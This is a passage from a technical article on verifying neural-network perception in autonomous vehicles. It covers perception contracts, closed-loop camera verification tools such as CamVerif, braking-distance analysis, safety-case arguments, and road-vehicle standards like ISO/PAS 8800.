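A perception contract is a more flexible form of error limit. For each true state of the vehicle, it specifies which values the perception software may report. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give it two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every environment considered, the software reports a permitted value.
- **Correctness:** whichever permitted value the controller receives, the vehicle stays within a chosen set of safe states.

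In the lane example, the contract permits any estimate within 0.3 m of the true offset. The calculation above proves correctness, but conformance has not yet been proved because it depends on the network.

Hsieh and colleagues constructed a contract for a simulated electric vehicle that keeps to its lane using LaneNet, a lane-detection network that takes images of 512 by 256 pixels. They divided offsets up to 1.2 m and heading errors up to 15° into as many as 160 cells. For each cell, they fitted a linear formula to at least 300 simulated images to capture the network's typical bias. They then used an optimiser to find how far a reported value could stray from that formula before the car's tracking error might grow at the next step. They used a program checker to confirm that the controller's code kept the error from growing for every value the contract permitted.

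Hsieh and colleagues counted how many sampled outputs satisfied the contract, rather than trying to prove conformance. The share was over 90 per cent in several of the smallest cells, but very low around the lane centre. A car that is already centred can hardly avoid a slight increase in its tracking error, so the contract permits almost no perception error there. They consider this a minor problem because the car is in a safe position. That is reasonable, but it means the formal argument is weakest where a well-driven car spends most of its time. They also warn against reading the 90 per cent as a probability that the system is safe, because the simulated images may not occur in the same proportions on the road.

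Miao and colleagues show what can happen when conformance fails. They simulated cruise control and lane keeping in 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car used LaneNet and a small YOLO detector, with a depth camera to help measure distance. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With the real networks, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane. (Miao and colleagues had deliberately chosen extreme weather for the other five settings.)

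Miao and colleagues then used the contract in reverse while the car was driving. A second network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of true and reported values, took each reported value and listed the true states that might have produced it. The controller acted on the riskiest of these states. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe, and those runs took only 2.8 per cent longer on average than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes missing from the list. Across the test data, the list included the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The researchers prove that the corrected car is safe if the list always includes the true state. The 12 runs that stayed unsafe did not meet this condition, which the researchers could check only by sampling.

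*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) similarly learns an error bound for each reported value, which the controller can take into account. In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues applied contracts to a landing aircraft and a drone flying through gates. Their method also identified conditions, such as a low sun, in which the system might be unsafe.

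A network verifier could check conformance if it had a model of the camera, because conformance is a condition on the network's outputs for a range of states. Santa Cruz and Shoukry do something close to this for aircraft landing. They divide the possible aircraft states into small regions and use the aircraft's dynamics to compute which control commands are safe in each. They then use the verifier to check whether the combined camera model and controller network can produce any other command. The safety requirement determines ψ, so no one has to choose an error threshold. The proof still depends on their very simple model of a runway.

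### Following every trajectory

Another approach is to verify the vehicle's movements directly, without a perception property. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, uses the fact that a digital image stays the same if the camera moves by a small enough distance. Space therefore divides into regions that each produce one image, and the network gives the same answer throughout a region. Their tool, AirVerif, follows these regions through a computer-generated scene. This worked for scenes with around 100 triangles, but detailed scenes have far too many regions to follow.

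A later tool called CamVerif, described by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, considers many images at once:

1. Take a region of possible vehicle positions and compute the range of values that each pixel could have from anywhere in it.
2. Use α,β-CROWN to find which directions the network might choose for images within those ranges: left, straight or right.
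3. Move the region in each of these directions for one control period and check whether it could hit an object.
4. If it could, divide the region into smaller pieces to find out whether the collision is real or an artefact of the pixel ranges.

The tool repeats these steps until every path reaches the target or it finds a real collision. The network may choose a poor direction in any number of frames as long as the vehicle recovers.

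The researchers tested CamVerif on a road-following drone and a warehouse robot. The drone's camera produced images of 49 by 49 pixels, and the robot's camera was similar. CamVerif settled 28 cases with targets 6.5 or 10.5 m away, proving 21 safe and finding a collision in seven. AirVerif hung on 13 of the 28. The largest scene, generated from a map of London, had 95,850 edges and took CamVerif about 76 hours. In one simple scene, the drone was safe from every starting point in a cube about 1 cm wide, but a 3 cm cube contained a starting point that led to a collision. When the researchers moved the target to 25.5 m away in five of the larger scenes, CamVerif had no answer after 20 hours.

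These are complete answers about a camera, a network and a vehicle working together, which few other studies provide. But only the vehicle moves in the scenes, and the camera always points in the same direction. A car at 50 km/h covers 25.5 m in less than two seconds. The scenes are also synthetic. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues cite an earlier driving study in which 93.3 per cent of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on a real track, and 62.5 per cent of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track.

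The braking study by Akinwande and colleagues comes closer to road driving. It follows the car for up to 238 control steps, or 11.9 seconds. The procedure builds on a method that Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) developed in *Closing the Loop* for controllers that receive the exact state instead of an image. That method represents the controller and the vehicle's physics over several steps as one large network, so that the bounds reflect how later states depend on earlier ones.

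For the grey images, 3,774 of the 6,536 proofs came from a backward analysis. The verifier tracks the car's motion forward for part of the run, then works back from the collision to show that the car can no longer reach it in the time left. More than half of the successful cells therefore needed reasoning about the car's future movement, which tighter bounds on single frames had not provided.

The car's physics also makes many perception errors irrelevant. In this benchmark, the car slows by 2.53 m/s² even with no braking command. In about 39 per cent of all combinations of distance and speed, this deceleration alone stops the car before the obstacle, whatever distance the network outputs. In roughly another 32 per cent, even full braking is too late. Perception can affect the outcome in only the remaining 29 per cent or so, so much of the time spent verifying that distances are accurate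 everywhere would go to cases where accuracy makes no difference.

The analysis conservatively allows the generator's latent variables to change freely at every step, so in the colour version the sun could jump from the horizon to directly overhead between two frames. A proof that allows such jumps is still valid, but harder to obtain. The analysis is less conservative about speed, assuming that the controller receives the exact value.

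### Leaving the rest to a safety argument

Engineers can verify the network alone, without modelling the whole vehicle, and support the remaining claims with tests and monitoring. The Audi proof covers only the network. It rules out one dangerous steering output but does not establish that the car stays on the road.

This division is practical for two reasons. A closed-loop proof requires a model of everything that affects the outcome, and in traffic that includes other drivers. The studies above avoid modeling them by using empty lanes, stationary obstacles and fixed buildings. A closed-loop proof may also become invalid when engineers change the brakes or the planner. A proof about the network remains true after such a change, although the error limit it established may no longer be sufficient.

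The result is a safety argument, in which each claim about the vehicle has its own evidence. For the car approaching a stationary obstacle, it might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| For every encoded image, the box has more than five sixths of the true height | solver's proof |
| The encoded images include nearly all frames the car will meet | labelled frames from many separate drives |
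| The detector never misses the obstacle in more than seven consecutive frames | recorded approaches in different conditions |
| The car can brake at 8 m/s² | track tests |
| Radar or a monitor catches longer failures | tests with the camera disabled or dazzled |

The safety argument fails if any one of its claims is false. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 40 m to stop, so a planner that waits until 30 m to brake will cause a crash even if every box is perfect and the proof is correct. The allowances for missed frames and short boxes also have to share the same 5 m, so engineers cannot use all of it for both. If the box can be a sixth too short when braking should begin, there is no room for even one missed frame.

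Testing the whole car would catch such interactions, but it would take too long to establish a very low accident rate. Habeeb and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Dividing the argument into claims makes each one easier to test, but the claims may fail together. Low sun could shorten the box, prolong a run of misses and leave the monitor's values within their recorded ranges at the same time. Multiplying the three small failure rates would then greatly understate the risk.

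I think engineers have very good reason to derive the perception property from the vehicle's requirement, even if they never attempt a closed-loop proof. In the braking example, doing so took a few lines of arithmetic and replaced an arbitrary IoU threshold with a condition that matters. The case for proving everything else in the same way is much weaker at present. A single limit for every frame can also be too strict. In the lane example, an isolated error of 0.6 m is twice the limit, but a car at the lane centre would move at most 0.4 m and remain safe. Tests that follow the car over many frames can account for this.

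### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

Standards for automated driving broadly follow the second approach by calling for an argument about the vehicle's risk. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when no component has failed but the system as designed cannot handle a situation, such as low sun dazzling a camera. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. A solver's proof could be part of the evidence under either standard, but a proof about single frames would not complete the argument.

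The most specific document for neural networks is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers undesired behaviour "at the vehicle level", including behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of an AI system, so a detector's failure to detect a pedestrian matters because of how the car then behaves.

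According to its published scope, the document describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. ISO says it focuses on machine learning without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks. An August 2024 draft has sections on deriving safety requirements, choosing metrics and thresholds, architectural measures and data. The scope does not require formal verification or give it special weight, although the detailed clauses could still mention it as one method among others. The document is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

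Europe's aviation regulator has been more explicit and expects formal verification to count as evidence of compliance. Audi and Airbus have also shown interest by supplying networks for verification research. But a manufacturer or regulator that relied on a proof to approve a vehicle would also have to accept the evidence for every other claim in the safety argument.
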